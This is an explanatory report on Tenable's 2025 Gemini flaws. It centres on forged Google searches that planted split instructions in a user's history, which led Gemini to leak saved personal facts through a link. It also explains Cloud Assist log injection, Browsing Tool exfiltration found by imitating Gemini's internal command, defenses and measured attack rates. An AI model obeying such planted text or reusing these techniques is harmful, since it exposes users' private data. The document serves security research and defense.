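# Search-history prompt injection against Gemini Search Personalization

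## The Gemini feature and the three flaws Tenable reported

Search-history prompt injection was a security flaw in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that let a malicious web page add searches to a visitor's Google search history. When Gemini later drew on that history to personalize an answer, it could follow the planted searches as instructions and leak facts it held about the visitor. In *The Trifecta* (2025), the security company Tenable reported this and two other Gemini flaws, after Google had rolled back the affected model.

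### Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. That text includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far, and whatever the assistant has fetched to answer, such as a web page, an email or a list of past searches. The software around the model joins these into one sequence, and the same layers process all of it. Current models therefore have no hard boundary in their architecture between instructions and data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) identifies this limitation as the root cause of the attacks described here.

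Developers label which text in the model's input came from the user and which came from a tool, and training is meant to teach the model to use tool text as information but never to follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether models internally assign text the role its label gives. They trained classifiers to detect the assigned role from a model's internal activity, and found that it depended more on the text's style than on its label, so a model treats a command on a web page as the user's if it sounds like a user's request. Across 1,000 attempts to make a tool-using model leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Search history is a difficult case on this account, because a planted entry has the same form as the queries the user typed.

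Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a language model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands into a website form, for example, and the database runs them. Programmers can stop SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent remedy, because inside the model there is only a next token to predict. David C concluded that developers should plan to limit the damage from prompt injection and not count on eliminating it.

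Google's own researchers see similar limits but have more confidence in training. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that training Gemini on examples of attacks made it harder to manipulate without noticeably reducing its other abilities, but they did not consider this sufficient by itself. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, so a more capable Gemini would not necessarily be safer.

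The attacker's text can reach the model in two ways. In direct prompt injection, the person using the assistant enters it, often to get around the assistant's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in material that the model reads while doing something for the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and showed, for example, that text invisible to a person reading a web page could still steer the Bing chatbot when it read the same page. If a user pastes in an attacker's prompt, Tenable counts that as direct injection, while Greshake and colleagues list it among the ways to deliver an indirect one. The search-history attack is indirect under either classification because the user neither typed nor pasted the planted searches, although the search history looks as if they had.

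Shi and colleagues give the indirect attack a compact form. The model's output is

y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv)),

where M is the model, x_user is the user's harmless request, d_priv is private data already in the model's context, and x_adv is the attacker's text. The attacker controls only the last term and usually knows neither of the others. The planted text therefore has to work for many users and many requests, and has to refer to the private data without containing it. It also has to take effect: an injected instruction can sit in the model's input without the model ever acting on it.

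### Gemini with personalization

Google launched the feature on 13 March 2025 under the name "Gemini with personalization." Citron (2025), in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps*, described it as an experiment that would let Gemini draw on a person's Google apps, beginning with Search. The feature ran on Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Tenable calls the feature the Search Personalization Model, shortened here to Search Personalization.

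Gemini could read a user's past searches only if the user selected "Personalization (experimental)" from the menu of models, gave permission to connect Search history, and had a Google account setting called Web & App Activity switched on. No other model in the menu had access to the history. With the feature on, the model first analyzed each prompt to determine whether past searches would improve the answer. Someone asking where to go on vacation or what hobby to take up might get suggestions based on months of earlier searches. When Android Authority tried it, the feature summarized recent activity and gave an overview of Gemini-related searches from the previous two months.

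Google offered Search Personalization to free and paying users, first on the web and then gradually on phones, in more than 45 languages. The feature was not available to people under 18, to accounts on Google Workspace (the company's office software for organizations) or its education service, or in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A malicious page might have added strange entries to the search history of a visitor who had never turned the feature on, but Gemini would not have used them for personalization.

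Citron presented the controls mainly as a way to protect users' privacy from Google's own product. A banner told users that the feature was drawing on their searches and offered a link to disconnect it, and the model could show which sources it had used for an answer. The user's permission determines whether Gemini may read the history, but it doesn't establish who wrote each entry.

Search history was one of several personal sources available to Gemini. Google's *Personalised help from Gemini* lists it separately from past chats and from saved information, the facts about a user that Gemini keeps between conversations. Users can enter these facts in the settings or ask Gemini to remember them during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the examples of preferring vegetarian recipes, not owning a car and being an English teacher. Users can view, edit and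 delete the entries or switch the feature off. Google introduced saved information for subscribers in November 2024. Android Authority's *Gemini will now also remember free users' preferences* (2025) reports that Google began extending it to free users in late February 2025, about two weeks before Search Personalization appeared.

Tenable also calls saved information "memories." Its advisory on the search-history flaw, *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025), says they might include names, locations, preferences and past tasks. How much an attacker could gain would have depended on what each user had asked Gemini to keep. The user's location was a further target.

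### Which history the attack changed

Accounts of the flaw disagree about where the planted searches were stored. Tenable's blog post referred to the victim's "Chrome search history" and, elsewhere, to "browsing history." Infosecurity Magazine's *Gemini Trifecta Highlights Dangers of Indirect Prompt Injection* repeated the first phrase, and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* repeated the second. Both phrases suggest a list stored by the browser. But Tenable's advisory placed the searches in the victim's "Google Search history," which Google keeps in the person's account.

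The advisory's wording fits how the feature worked. Search Personalization required Web & App Activity, the setting that saves a signed-in person's searches to their Google account. The browser keeps a separate record, which Google warns may remain after the user deletes the searches from the account. Google's *Find & control your Web & App Activity* describes an additional checkbox that must be selected for Chrome history to be saved to the account too. Citron named only Search history as the source for the new feature.

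Clearing the browser's history would not have removed a planted search, because the search was saved to the user's Google account. The user would have had to delete it in My Activity, the page where Google lists saved activity. There is no obvious reason the attack would have needed Chrome, since it worked by sending the visitor's browser to Google Search. A visitor in Chrome's Incognito mode was probably safe, because Google does not save those searches to the account.

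### The Gemini Trifecta

Tenable published the three flaws together on 30 September 2025, after Google had addressed all of them, and named them the Gemini Trifecta. Its advisories credit the researcher Liv Matan, and two of them had come out earlier that year.

The flaws share an attack structure with two parts. Infiltration gets instructions into the text that Gemini processes, and exfiltration moves private data to a place the attacker controls. Tenable began by observing that Google had already put considerable work into preventing exfiltration. In an older attack, an assistant was made to display an image from the attacker's server with private data written into the image's address, so the data left as soon as the browser loaded the image. Gemini no longer displayed such images. It also redirected links through a Google address, cut off some suspicious output and sometimes refused to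 answer when it detected an injection. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described further measures, including a filter that removes suspicious web addresses from Gemini's responses. Matan asked whether an attacker who got instructions in could still get private data out.

Besides planting searches in a person's history, the other way in was through Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps customers of Google Cloud, the company's service for renting computing power. Cloud Assist can summarize logs, which are a system's records of events such as incoming requests. Each request from a browser normally includes a short line called the User-Agent, which identifies the software that sent it. The sender can write anything there, and the text goes into the log.

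Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes the next steps of the attack. Matan sent a request to a mock victim's cloud service with instructions in the User-Agent line, written so that they would appear to Gemini to be outside the log entry. When the victim asked Cloud Assist to explain the entry, Gemini followed the instructions and included in its summary a link to a phishing page designed to collect the victim's password. The victim could see the injected text only by expanding a section marked "Additional prompt details." A general question, such as one about the latest activity in the victim's cloud environment, could also lead Gemini to the log without the victim pressing the button to explain that entry.

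The attacker needed no account with the victim's organization and could have sent the same text to many public services, hoping somebody would ask Gemini about the logs. Tenable also described a more serious version, in which the instructions would have Gemini look up the victim's cloud resources or faulty access settings and put the results in a link. It argued that Gemini's permissions should make this possible, but its published demonstration used the phishing link.

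Tenable reported the Cloud Assist flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google declared it fixed on 5 March 2025. Google stopped turning web addresses into clickable links in log summaries, so a planted link would appear as plain text with its address visible. That makes the phishing attempt much easier to spot, but it is unclear from the description of the fix whether Gemini would still follow an instruction it found in a log.

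The third flaw let an attacker extract the user's data through Gemini's Browsing Tool, which could fetch a live web page and summarize it. A web address can carry extra data after a question mark, and the server receives that data with the request. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which instructions in the prompt had Gemini insert the user's saved information into an address on the attacker's server and then fetch the page, which sent the information to that server. Gemini did not need to display a link or an image, the user did not have to click anything, and Gemini did not ask for confirmation.

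Tenable's researchers first tried a plain instruction to send saved information to an outside site. It failed, which Tenable attributed to Gemini recognizing the request as suspicious. The researchers then used "Show thinking," a feature that displays the model's reasoning, to find the form of the internal command Gemini used to browse. They wrote their next prompt in that form, with a placeholder for the saved information, and told Gemini to note that information first. Gemini filled in the placeholder and made the request, and the researchers found the mock victim's data in their own server's records. The placeholder solved the problem in Shi and colleagues' formula because it let the attacker ask for the private data without knowing any of it.

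Tenable rated this flaw High and the other two Medium. Matan reported it on 16 April 2025, Google said it was fixed on 18 June, and Tenable confirmed the next day that the method no longer worked. Google described the change publicly in a single sentence, saying that it now prevents exfiltration through browsing in indirect prompt injections.

An attacker could not exploit the Browsing Tool flaw alone, because the malicious instruction still had to reach Gemini. Matan's demonstration used a test prompt written for the purpose. Combined with a successful injection, Tenable wrote, the flaw offered "a reliable attack path from infiltration to exfiltration." In Tenable's account of the search-history attack, data left by a less reliable route, a link in Gemini's reply that the victim had to click. Google's changes to Cloud Assist and the Browsing Tool both limited what data could leave. For the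 search-history flaw, Google rolled back the model that had been processing the searches.

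## How a page visit became a data leak

The attack began when someone who was signed in to a Google account opened the attacker's web page. The page contained JavaScript, code that runs in the browser, which made the visitor's browser search Google for text the attacker had written. The visitor did not have to type or click anything, and the page did not have to mention Gemini.

### From the page to the search history

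A Google search is an ordinary web request with the query written into the address, so a web page can run a search by sending a visitor's browser to that address. The browser normally attaches the cookies that Google set when the visitor signed in, which link the search to the visitor's account. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, in which one site makes a visitor's browser send a request that another site treats as the visitor's own. Researchers had already used this technique to alter search histories in 2013.

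If the results page had loaded, it would have replaced the attacker's page and shown the visitor a strange search. Matan's script prevented this by starting to load the search in the main browser tab, then interrupting the load a fraction of a second later. By then Google had logged the search, but the browser had not yet switched pages. Google evidently records a search when the request arrives, whether or not anyone sees the results. Because the attacker's page stayed open, Tenable could plant several searches during one visit.

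Loading a new address in the main tab is called top-level navigation. The script could have been less conspicuous if it had loaded the searches in a frame, a window embedded in the page, but Tenable found that Google seemed to log only top-level navigation. Tenable gives no reason, but one can infer a possible explanation from how browsers handle cookies. *SameSite cookie recipes*, part of Google's web.dev guidance for developers, says that cookies in an embedded frame count as third-party cookies and that a site that needs them there must mark them for that use. Cookies with the more restrictive "Lax" setting are sent with top-level navigation, and according to *SameSite Wiki*, a request from a frame does not qualify as top-level. A search in a frame may therefore have reached Google without the cookies that identified the account, so Google would not have known whose history to add it to.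 This depends on how Google had set its cookies and whether the browser blocked third-party cookies.

### Fitting the instruction into searches

Gemini did not process searches that were too long or contained certain characters. Tenable does not specify the limits, but they led Matan to split the instruction into three searches. Matan used one to address Gemini by name and tell it to follow the instructions that came next, and another to introduce a made-up word as a placeholder for the user's saved information. The remaining search was an instruction to reply, if the user typed "Hello," with a link whose address contained the placeholder. Gemini had to connect the three searches and replace the placeholder with the real information.

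The script chose one of the three searches at random each time, about every two seconds in the version in Tenable's advisory. Choosing all three at least once takes 5.5 tries on average, so if Google logged every attempt, a visitor would have had to keep the page open for about 11 seconds before the whole instruction was in their history. Someone who left immediately might have ended up with only part of it.

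Repetition also helped when the victim searched a lot, because the model could easily miss a few planted entries among hundreds of genuine ones. Tenable reports that flooding the history made the attack "much more reliable" in such cases, but does not report how many searches this took or how much the reliability improved. Dozens of odd entries addressed to Gemini would also be easier to notice for anyone who checked their saved activity.

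### From the search history to the reply

After the visit, the attacker only had to wait, because the planted searches stayed in the account until someone deleted them. In the test for Android Authority's *Demo* (2025), the feature could summarize two months of activity, so a search planted weeks earlier might still have reached the model. One visit could also have affected several conversations, because the searches stayed in the account after the model read them.

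Tenable's screenshot shows Gemini responding to the trigger word "Hello" with the attacker's link, so Gemini must already have read the planted text. Citron had said that Gemini would use past searches only when they helped, and they are little help in answering a greeting. The model may have received the search history with every prompt and then decided whether to use it, or an earlier message in the same conversation may have brought the history in. Tenable does not address this. If the model received the history every time, Google's relevance check offered no protection, because the model would have read the attacker's instructions before deciding whether they were relevant.

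A greeting is a convenient trigger because many people begin a conversation with one, and it gives Gemini no other task to complete. This trigger would not have worked on someone who went straight to a question about vacations. An attacker could have chosen a different trigger or planted several, but Tenable demonstrated only this one.

### An example

Suppose Nora has asked Gemini to remember that she is a nurse in Denver and is allergic to peanuts. She uses Search Personalization, and one evening she reads a page about hiking routes that contains the script. The next morning she opens Gemini, with the personalization model still selected, and types "Hello." The attacker's server is at collector.example, a placeholder address.

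| Where | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Nora's search history | Her own searches, such as "wide hiking boots" and "Denver weather Saturday," mixed with repeated copies of the three planted searches. Together these ask Gemini to follow instructions, make the word "zaza" stand for her saved information, and request a link to collector.example with "zaza" in the address if she says hello. |
| Gemini's context | Nora's message, "Hello"; her saved information; her own searches; and the planted searches. |
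| Gemini's reply | A link that reads "Click here" and leads to `collector.example/nurse-Denver-peanut-allergy`. |

In the formula from Shi and colleagues, "Hello" is x_user, the saved information is d_priv and the planted searches are x_adv. The private data and the attacker's text come together only in Gemini's context. The hiking page never had access to what Gemini remembered about Nora, and the attacker could write the searches without knowing that she was a nurse.

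At this point the information is on Nora's screen, but the attacker gets nothing from that conversation unless she clicks the link. If she does, her browser requests the address from collector.example, and the server can record the full address, including the words after the slash, even if it doesn't return a page.

Nora's genuine searches were also in the context and could be just as sensitive. A planted instruction might have requested those instead, although Tenable did not demonstrate this. The evidence on location is less clear than the title of Tenable's advisory suggests. The title lists location separately from memory, but the published searches contain requests only for saved information. Tenable reports that Gemini's replies included location data, but does not make clear whether it came from a saved fact or a separate estimate of the user's location.

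### The preconditions

For the attack to succeed, all of the following had to happen:

- The victim used Search Personalization, with an eligible account and the required settings.
- The victim's browser was signed in to the same account, outside Incognito mode, when it opened the attacker's page.
- The browser ran the page's JavaScript, and the page stayed open long enough for Google to log all three parts of the instruction.
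- The planted searches were still in the account when the victim next used Gemini.
- Gemini held saved information that was worth stealing.
- The victim selected the personalization model and typed the trigger.
- Gemini read the planted searches, pieced them together and followed them.
- Google's filters did not block the reply or remove the link.
- The victim clicked the link.

Anyone who regularly used the feature and had given Gemini facts to remember would already have met several of these conditions. An attacker's main uncertainties were whether such a person would visit the page, whether Gemini would follow the injected instructions, and whether the person would click.

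Tenable published screenshots and a video showing that Gemini followed the injected instructions at least once. Google paid a bounty for the report, which suggests that it considered the problem genuine. But a language model can respond differently to the same input, and Tenable did not report how many times it tried the attack or how often the attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues measured attacks on Gemini across a dataset of exfiltration scenarios, the kind of test needed to estimate a success rate. Tenable also did not report any real victims.

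Tenable's demonstration is good evidence that the attack was possible, but weak evidence of how dangerous it was in practice. KBI.Media's *Tenable Exposes AI Flaws in Google Gemini* carried a headline about data stolen from "millions," referring to all three flaws together. The number affected by the search-history flaw would depend on how many people had turned on an experimental feature, and Tenable doesn't give that figure.

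### How much the victim had to do

Tenable wrote that its two ways of getting instructions into Gemini required "almost no social engineering," meaning that the attacker hardly had to deceive anyone. This is reasonable when compared, as Tenable intended, with attacks that require persuading the user to have an assistant summarize a malicious page. Nora only had to open a page about hiking, and she didn't have to use Gemini at the time. Attackers can bring people to a page in many ways, including through advertisements and links in messages.

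The attacker still had to convince the user to visit the site, as SecurityWeek explained while repeating Tenable's claim that the attacks needed little or no social engineering. That claim concerned only how the instructions got in. To get the data out, the victim had to click a link that Gemini had produced for no apparent reason. A cautious user might well have ignored "Click here" as a reply to "Hello," but the link came from an assistant the user presumably trusted. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* identifies this indirection as a new advantage for attackers. A more persuasive message might have attracted more clicks, but Tenable did not test any version on people who were unaware of the attack.

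Users could also have noticed that something was wrong. The planted searches were visible in the account, as was the attacker's link in the reply. Gemini could also show which sources it had used, so a user who looked might have discovered that a reply to a greeting drew on search history. Few people would have checked, but KBI.Media's description of theft "without a user ever realising it" still fits the Browsing Tool flaw better than this one.

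### Why a link could still leak data

In Tenable's demonstration of the search-history attack, the data left through a link. This seems at first to contradict Tenable's statement that Gemini no longer handled links as it once had, and that Google had mitigated the simple leaks that links used to allow.

The leak was possible partly because Gemini blocked all outside images but still displayed links, which are useful. Google removed only the links it considered suspicious, using Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites. Checkmarx, a software security company, pointed out that such a service can block a site only after identifying it as malicious. An attacker could register a new address and use it before Google had any reason to distrust it.

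Redirecting links through Google does not necessarily prevent a leak. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) describes these redirects in the Gemini assistant in Colab, Google's online programming notebook. Clicking a link opened a Google page that asked the user to confirm before continuing. A user who confirmed was still sent to the original address, with any data in it. Links to Google's own sites skipped the confirmation page, and the blog's demonstration used one to send a name, an email address and the notebook's code to a script that its author had set up on a Google service. Tenable does not mention whether its victim saw a confirmation page, which would have required a second click.

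The timing makes it unlikely that Google strengthened its handling of links after the demonstration. Tenable reported the search-history flaw on 4 April 2025 and the Browsing Tool flaw 12 days later, and its advisory on the second flaw already describes the restrictions on links as earlier measures. Another possible explanation is that the experimental personalization model lacked a protection that other versions of Gemini had. The simplest reading is that Google had made leaks through links harder but not impossible, and that Tenable's summary overstated how complete the defense was.

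On 5 October 2025, five days after Tenable published the Trifecta, Checkmarx reported to Google that a Gemini link could still carry private data to an attacker if the user clicked it. Google closed the report four days later as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and replied that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Google evidently did not consider a one-click leak a serious flaw by itself. Tenable's attack also let a stranger plant the instruction that produced the link.

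### The severity rating and the missing click

Tenable rated the search-history flaw Medium and the Browsing Tool flaw High, although both exposed saved information and location. It did not explain the difference or publish a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard method that considers whether the victim has to do anything. The most likely reason is that the search-history attack needed the victim to click at the last step and could fail there, while the Browsing Tool attack needed no click.

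Combining the two flaws could in principle have made the click unnecessary. The planted searches would have contained an instruction for Gemini to fetch an address containing Nora's saved information, and the attacker would have received the data while Gemini was preparing its reply. Both flaws were open at the same time for at least nine weeks, since Google did not fix the Browsing Tool until 18 June and was still working on the search-history flaw in July.

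It is less certain whether the combination would have worked. Android Authority found that only the personalization model could read the search history, so that model would also have needed access to the Browsing Tool. Tenable does not establish that it did. The attacker would also have had to fit the browsing command into short searches without forbidden characters. The prompt that worked in Tenable's tests depended on imitating Gemini's internal command, and splitting that command across several searches might have made it less effective.

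Tenable demonstrated the two flaws separately and did not show them working together. Its claim that the Browsing Tool made exfiltration reliable after a successful injection is plausible in general, but no one has published a test of it with search history. Even if the combination had worked, the victim would still have had to visit the attacker's page and later start a conversation with Gemini.

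## What Google changed and what it did not disclose

Tenable reported the search-history flaw to Google on 4 April 2025, and Google classified it as an "Abuse Risk" the next day. Google filed a bug with the responsible product team on 8 April and awarded a bounty on 10 April. For the next two months, Tenable kept asking for updates, and Google replied that it had none or was still working on the problem.

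In June Tenable twice reminded Google of the planned publication date. Google asked on 1 July for a 48-hour delay, and on 10 July it was still working on the flaw. It then asked Tenable to wait until 25 July because it had "very active mitigation work" under way. Tenable agreed and published its advisory on 25 July, 112 days after reporting the flaw. The advisory gives no date on which the attack stopped working.

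Google fixed the Browsing Tool flaw in 63 days, and Tenable confirmed the fix a day later. The timeline for the search-history flaw contains no such confirmation. Google classified both flaws as an "Abuse Risk," so the classification does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that Google could address the first flaw by restricting the Browsing Tool alone, while the search-history attack depended on Google Search, the account's saved activity and Gemini together.

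### The rollback

According to Tenable's advisory, Google rolled back the vulnerable model, which "minimized the immediate risk," and continued to harden related personalization features. Tenable also credited some of Google's general defenses against prompt injection with further protection. Only the rollback was a completed change made for this flaw. In September Tenable described all three Trifecta flaws as remediated, but the hardening of search personalization as still continuing.

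Tenable does not specify whether Google's rollback restored an older version of the personalization model or removed the option from Gemini's menu. The date of the rollback is not public either. Google may have rolled the model back in April as an emergency measure and spent the following months on a more lasting repair, or the rollback may have resulted from the work in July. Without the date, people who used the feature that spring cannot tell how long they were exposed.

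In either case, the rollback took away the version of Gemini that had followed the planted searches. This was a sensible first response, since it reduced the risk at once and cost users only an experimental feature. But it would not by itself have changed the other parts of the attack:

- Google Search could still have logged a search that a malicious page started and then interrupted. Neither of Tenable's accounts of the fix mentions a change to this.
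- A later model with access to the history could have read searches already planted in people's accounts.
- Gemini could still display a link containing private data, the problem Google declined to fix when Checkmarx reported it.

An older model is not necessarily better at distinguishing a user's own searches from an attacker's, so the rollback protected users only until Google gave another model access to the same history. Showing that the weakness was gone would require planting searches again and testing them on a newer personalized Gemini, and Tenable's advisory records no such retest.

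### Where the layered defenses could interrupt the attack

Google described its general defenses on 13 June 2025, while it was still working on the search-history flaw. Tenable does not say which of them helped against this attack, but Google's descriptions indicate where each could have applied.

| Defense | How it works | Where it could interrupt the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Google trains Gemini on examples of injected instructions so that it learns to ignore them. | When Gemini reads the planted searches. |
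| Content classifiers | Separate models look for malicious instructions and filter them out. | Before the searches reach Gemini, if Google applies the classifiers to search history. |
| Security reminders | Text added around the prompt reminds Gemini to do the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. | When Gemini reads the planted searches. |
| Link and image sanitization | Gemini does not display outside images, and Google removes links it considers suspicious. | When Gemini writes the link, if Google already distrusts the address. |
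| User confirmation | Gemini asks before some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. | Probably nowhere, because Gemini only has to display a link. |
| Notifications | Google tells the user when it has stopped an attack. | Only after another defense has worked. The notice might lead the user to look for the planted searches. |

All six act after the searches are in the account. Google Search would have to prevent a web page from adding them, for example by requiring a token that an outside page cannot supply.

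The first two defenses may not have covered Search Personalization when Tenable tested it. Google described the training as an improvement to Gemini 2.5, but the feature launched on a Gemini 2.0 model. Google was still introducing the classifiers in June, and it gave emails and files as examples without mentioning search history.

Splitting the instruction into three searches might have helped it get past a classifier that checked each entry separately, because a search that defines a made-up word looks fairly harmless on its own. But the attacker needed all three parts, so a classifier that recognized any one of them could have broken the instruction by removing every copy of that part. The security reminders may have been less effective than usual here, because they direct Gemini back to the user's task, and a user who types "Hello" has not given it one.

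### How well the defenses worked in tests

The 2025 study by Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured several defenses of this kind. In each test, Gemini's context contained a fictional user's private data, such as a passport number. The user asked Gemini to summarize an email or calendar event in which the researchers had hidden an instruction. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini issued a working command that sent the correct data to the attacker, for example in an email. The same hidden text also had to work across conversations containing different data, as a planted search would have to.

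The researchers used automated methods to improve the hidden text by trial and error:

- **Beam Search** added random tokens to a plain instruction and kept those that made Gemini more likely to obey.
- **Actor-Critic** used one model to propose wordings and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely each wording was to succeed.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** also used ordinary language, but needed to see only Gemini's responses.

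In every scenario, at least one attack method succeeded on more than 70% of the test examples against Gemini 2.0 with no defenses. Producing a highly effective attack text cost less than $10.

For Gemini 2.5, the researchers added training examples in which the model carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. They then reran the attacks, optimizing the hidden text against the new model. The table shows how often each method obtained a passport number.

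| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points, with the largest drops for Beam Search. Tenable's planted searches were in ordinary language, so the smaller drops for TAP and Actor-Critic are more relevant to them. An attacker would also have had trouble planting Beam Search's random strings, because the searches Gemini would process were limited in length and characters.

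Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 with attack texts optimized for Gemini 2.0, without adapting them. These texts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, which made the newer model look safer than it was. A retest of the search-history attack would have the same problem. If Tenable's original searches failed on a current Gemini, an attacker might still succeed by rewording them.

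Combining defenses worked better. When the researchers added a warning after the retrieved text not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate in the calendar test was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning resembles the security reminders in Google's products, but such a strict rule would be awkward for a personalized assistant, which is supposed to use private information in its answers.

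These figures show that training alone left Gemini 2.5 vulnerable to a persistent attacker. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), which summarizes the study, acknowledges that "no model is completely immune." The figures do not estimate how often Tenable's attack would have worked, because the researchers tested the model without the filters in Google's products. The private data in their tests also left through a command that Gemini issued, whereas Tenable's attack required the user to click a link.

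*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes prompt injection as "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools, outside researchers and public reports, then reproduces each new one and generates variations. It uses these to retrain its classifiers and Gemini itself. When a problem is urgent, Google can change settings, such as the rules for removing links, which is faster than retraining a model.

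Google measures how much a new defense helps by simulating attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with the defense on and then off. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates. Gavish writes about Workspace and does not mention search history.

The AI security company Gray Swan ran a three-week contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models through material the models read. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable, with 8.5% of attacks succeeding, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An attack counted as successful only if the model did something harmful and also hid it from the user. Tenable's attack probably would not have counted because its link was visible, so the contest may understate how often Gemini would produce such a link.

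Gemini seems to have become substantially harder to attack since Gemini 2.5, though it is not immune. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor that tests attacks on AI agents doing office work, includes successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the newer Gemini models. PromptArmor knows of no other benchmark that includes successful attacks on that model. Because *FrontierBreach* covers business tasks, it is only indirect evidence about searches planted in a personal account.

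### Personal Intelligence

Google connected Gemini to search history again in January 2026, as part of a broader feature called Personal Intelligence. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a test version that let paying subscribers in the United States connect Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search with a single tap. The feature worked with every model in Gemini's menu. In 2025 Google could limit the danger by rolling back one experimental model, but a similar flaw in Personal Intelligence might require it to disconnect Search from every model.

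In March 2026, Google extended the feature to free users in the United States (*Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people*, 2026). The extension covered the Gemini app, Gemini in the Chrome browser, and AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers questions in conversation. As in 2025, Workspace accounts for businesses and schools could not use the feature.

Google has continued to expand the feature. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, eligible users can now also connect their contacts, files, calendar and Google Wallet, which holds payment information. The Search connection covers ordinary searches and saved data from AI Mode, Maps, Shopping and several other services. On 23 November 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced connections from AI Mode to Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app. *Google Search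 AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Wallet came first, with the other two due within weeks.

AI Mode also began tailoring its answers to a user's recent searches, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). Users manage the connections on a settings page that Google calls "Search Personalization," which is also this report's name for the 2025 feature.

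These connections could make a successful injection more damaging. Tenable's demonstration targeted the facts a user had asked Gemini to remember, but an assistant with access to email, files and payment details could have much more private data in its context when it reads a planted instruction. Google has limited some of the possible harm by not letting AI Mode move money. AI Mode can still read financial information from Wallet, however, and the restriction would not stop an attacker from obtaining that information.

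In its January and March launch announcements, Google emphasizes privacy and control: Personal Intelligence is off by default, and users can choose which apps to connect and use temporary chats without personalization. Neither announcement mentions prompt injection or a specific protection for search history. Google's general defenses presumably apply, and today's models resist injections better than the one Tenable attacked. Google's published descriptions do not make clear whether it still logs interrupted searches. If it does, a malicious page might still be able to put text where Gemini will read it, and safety would depend on Gemini ignoring that text or a filter catching it.

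Users have some ways to notice a planted search. Woodward wrote that Gemini tries to identify the personal information behind an answer, and Newsroom America reports that AI Mode will soon have an icon for viewing that information. Deleting the search might not help immediately. Google warns that Gemini's responses may take days to reflect the deletion of data from a connected app.

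## Other attacks that plant text for an assistant to read later

Web pages could add searches to a visitor's Google account long before Gemini existed. In 2013, Xing, Meng and colleagues used this method in *Take This Personally* to change which websites Google ranked highly for a particular person. They also manipulated recommendations on YouTube and Amazon, and called all three "pollution attacks."

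### Forged searches in 2013

Cross-site request forgery works because a browser's cookies show which account a request belongs to, but not whether the account's owner meant to make it. The security company LayerX lists password changes and money transfers as typical targets. If a service saves searches and uses them for personalization, every search also changes the account, even though it looks like a harmless request for information.

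Xing and colleagues put the address of a Google search in an invisible frame on a web page. Google's results page included an instruction not to display it in another site's frame, but the attack still worked because the browser received that instruction only after sending the search request. Tenable's script also relied on Google logging a search the visitor never saw, although by 2025 it had to use the main tab.

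A person's last few Google searches had a strong, brief effect on their results, so someone who searched for "inexpensive furniture" and then "maternity clothes" would tend to see inexpensive maternity clothes. Their full search history had a weaker effect that lasted longer.

For the short-term attack, the researchers chose 2,136 websites that ranked second to 30th in shopping searches. They planted one to three keywords distinctive to each site and repeated the original search. For the long-term attack, they planted 25 keywords, and the site had to keep its higher position through 20 unrelated searches. A site already on the first page counted as a success if it rose at all, and a lower site counted if it reached the first page.

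| Attack | Sites already on the first page | Sites on the second or third page |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 371 of 846 rose (44%) | 358 of 1,290 reached the first page (28%) |
| Long-term | 851 of 4,959 rose (17%) | 80 of 11,020 reached the first page (0.7%) |

Most of these tests used new accounts with no search history, on which about two-thirds of the short-term attempts failed. The researchers then repeated the successful attacks on the accounts of ten volunteers who had searched Google extensively. Of the 729 successful short-term attacks, 97.1% still worked, compared with 77.78% of the successful long-term ones. A real person's earlier searches therefore rarely stopped a short-term attack that had worked on a new account.

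The short-term effect disappeared after four searches or ten minutes, whichever came first. Successful long-term attacks lasted longer, and 72 of 100 promoted sites kept their position after 60 more searches.
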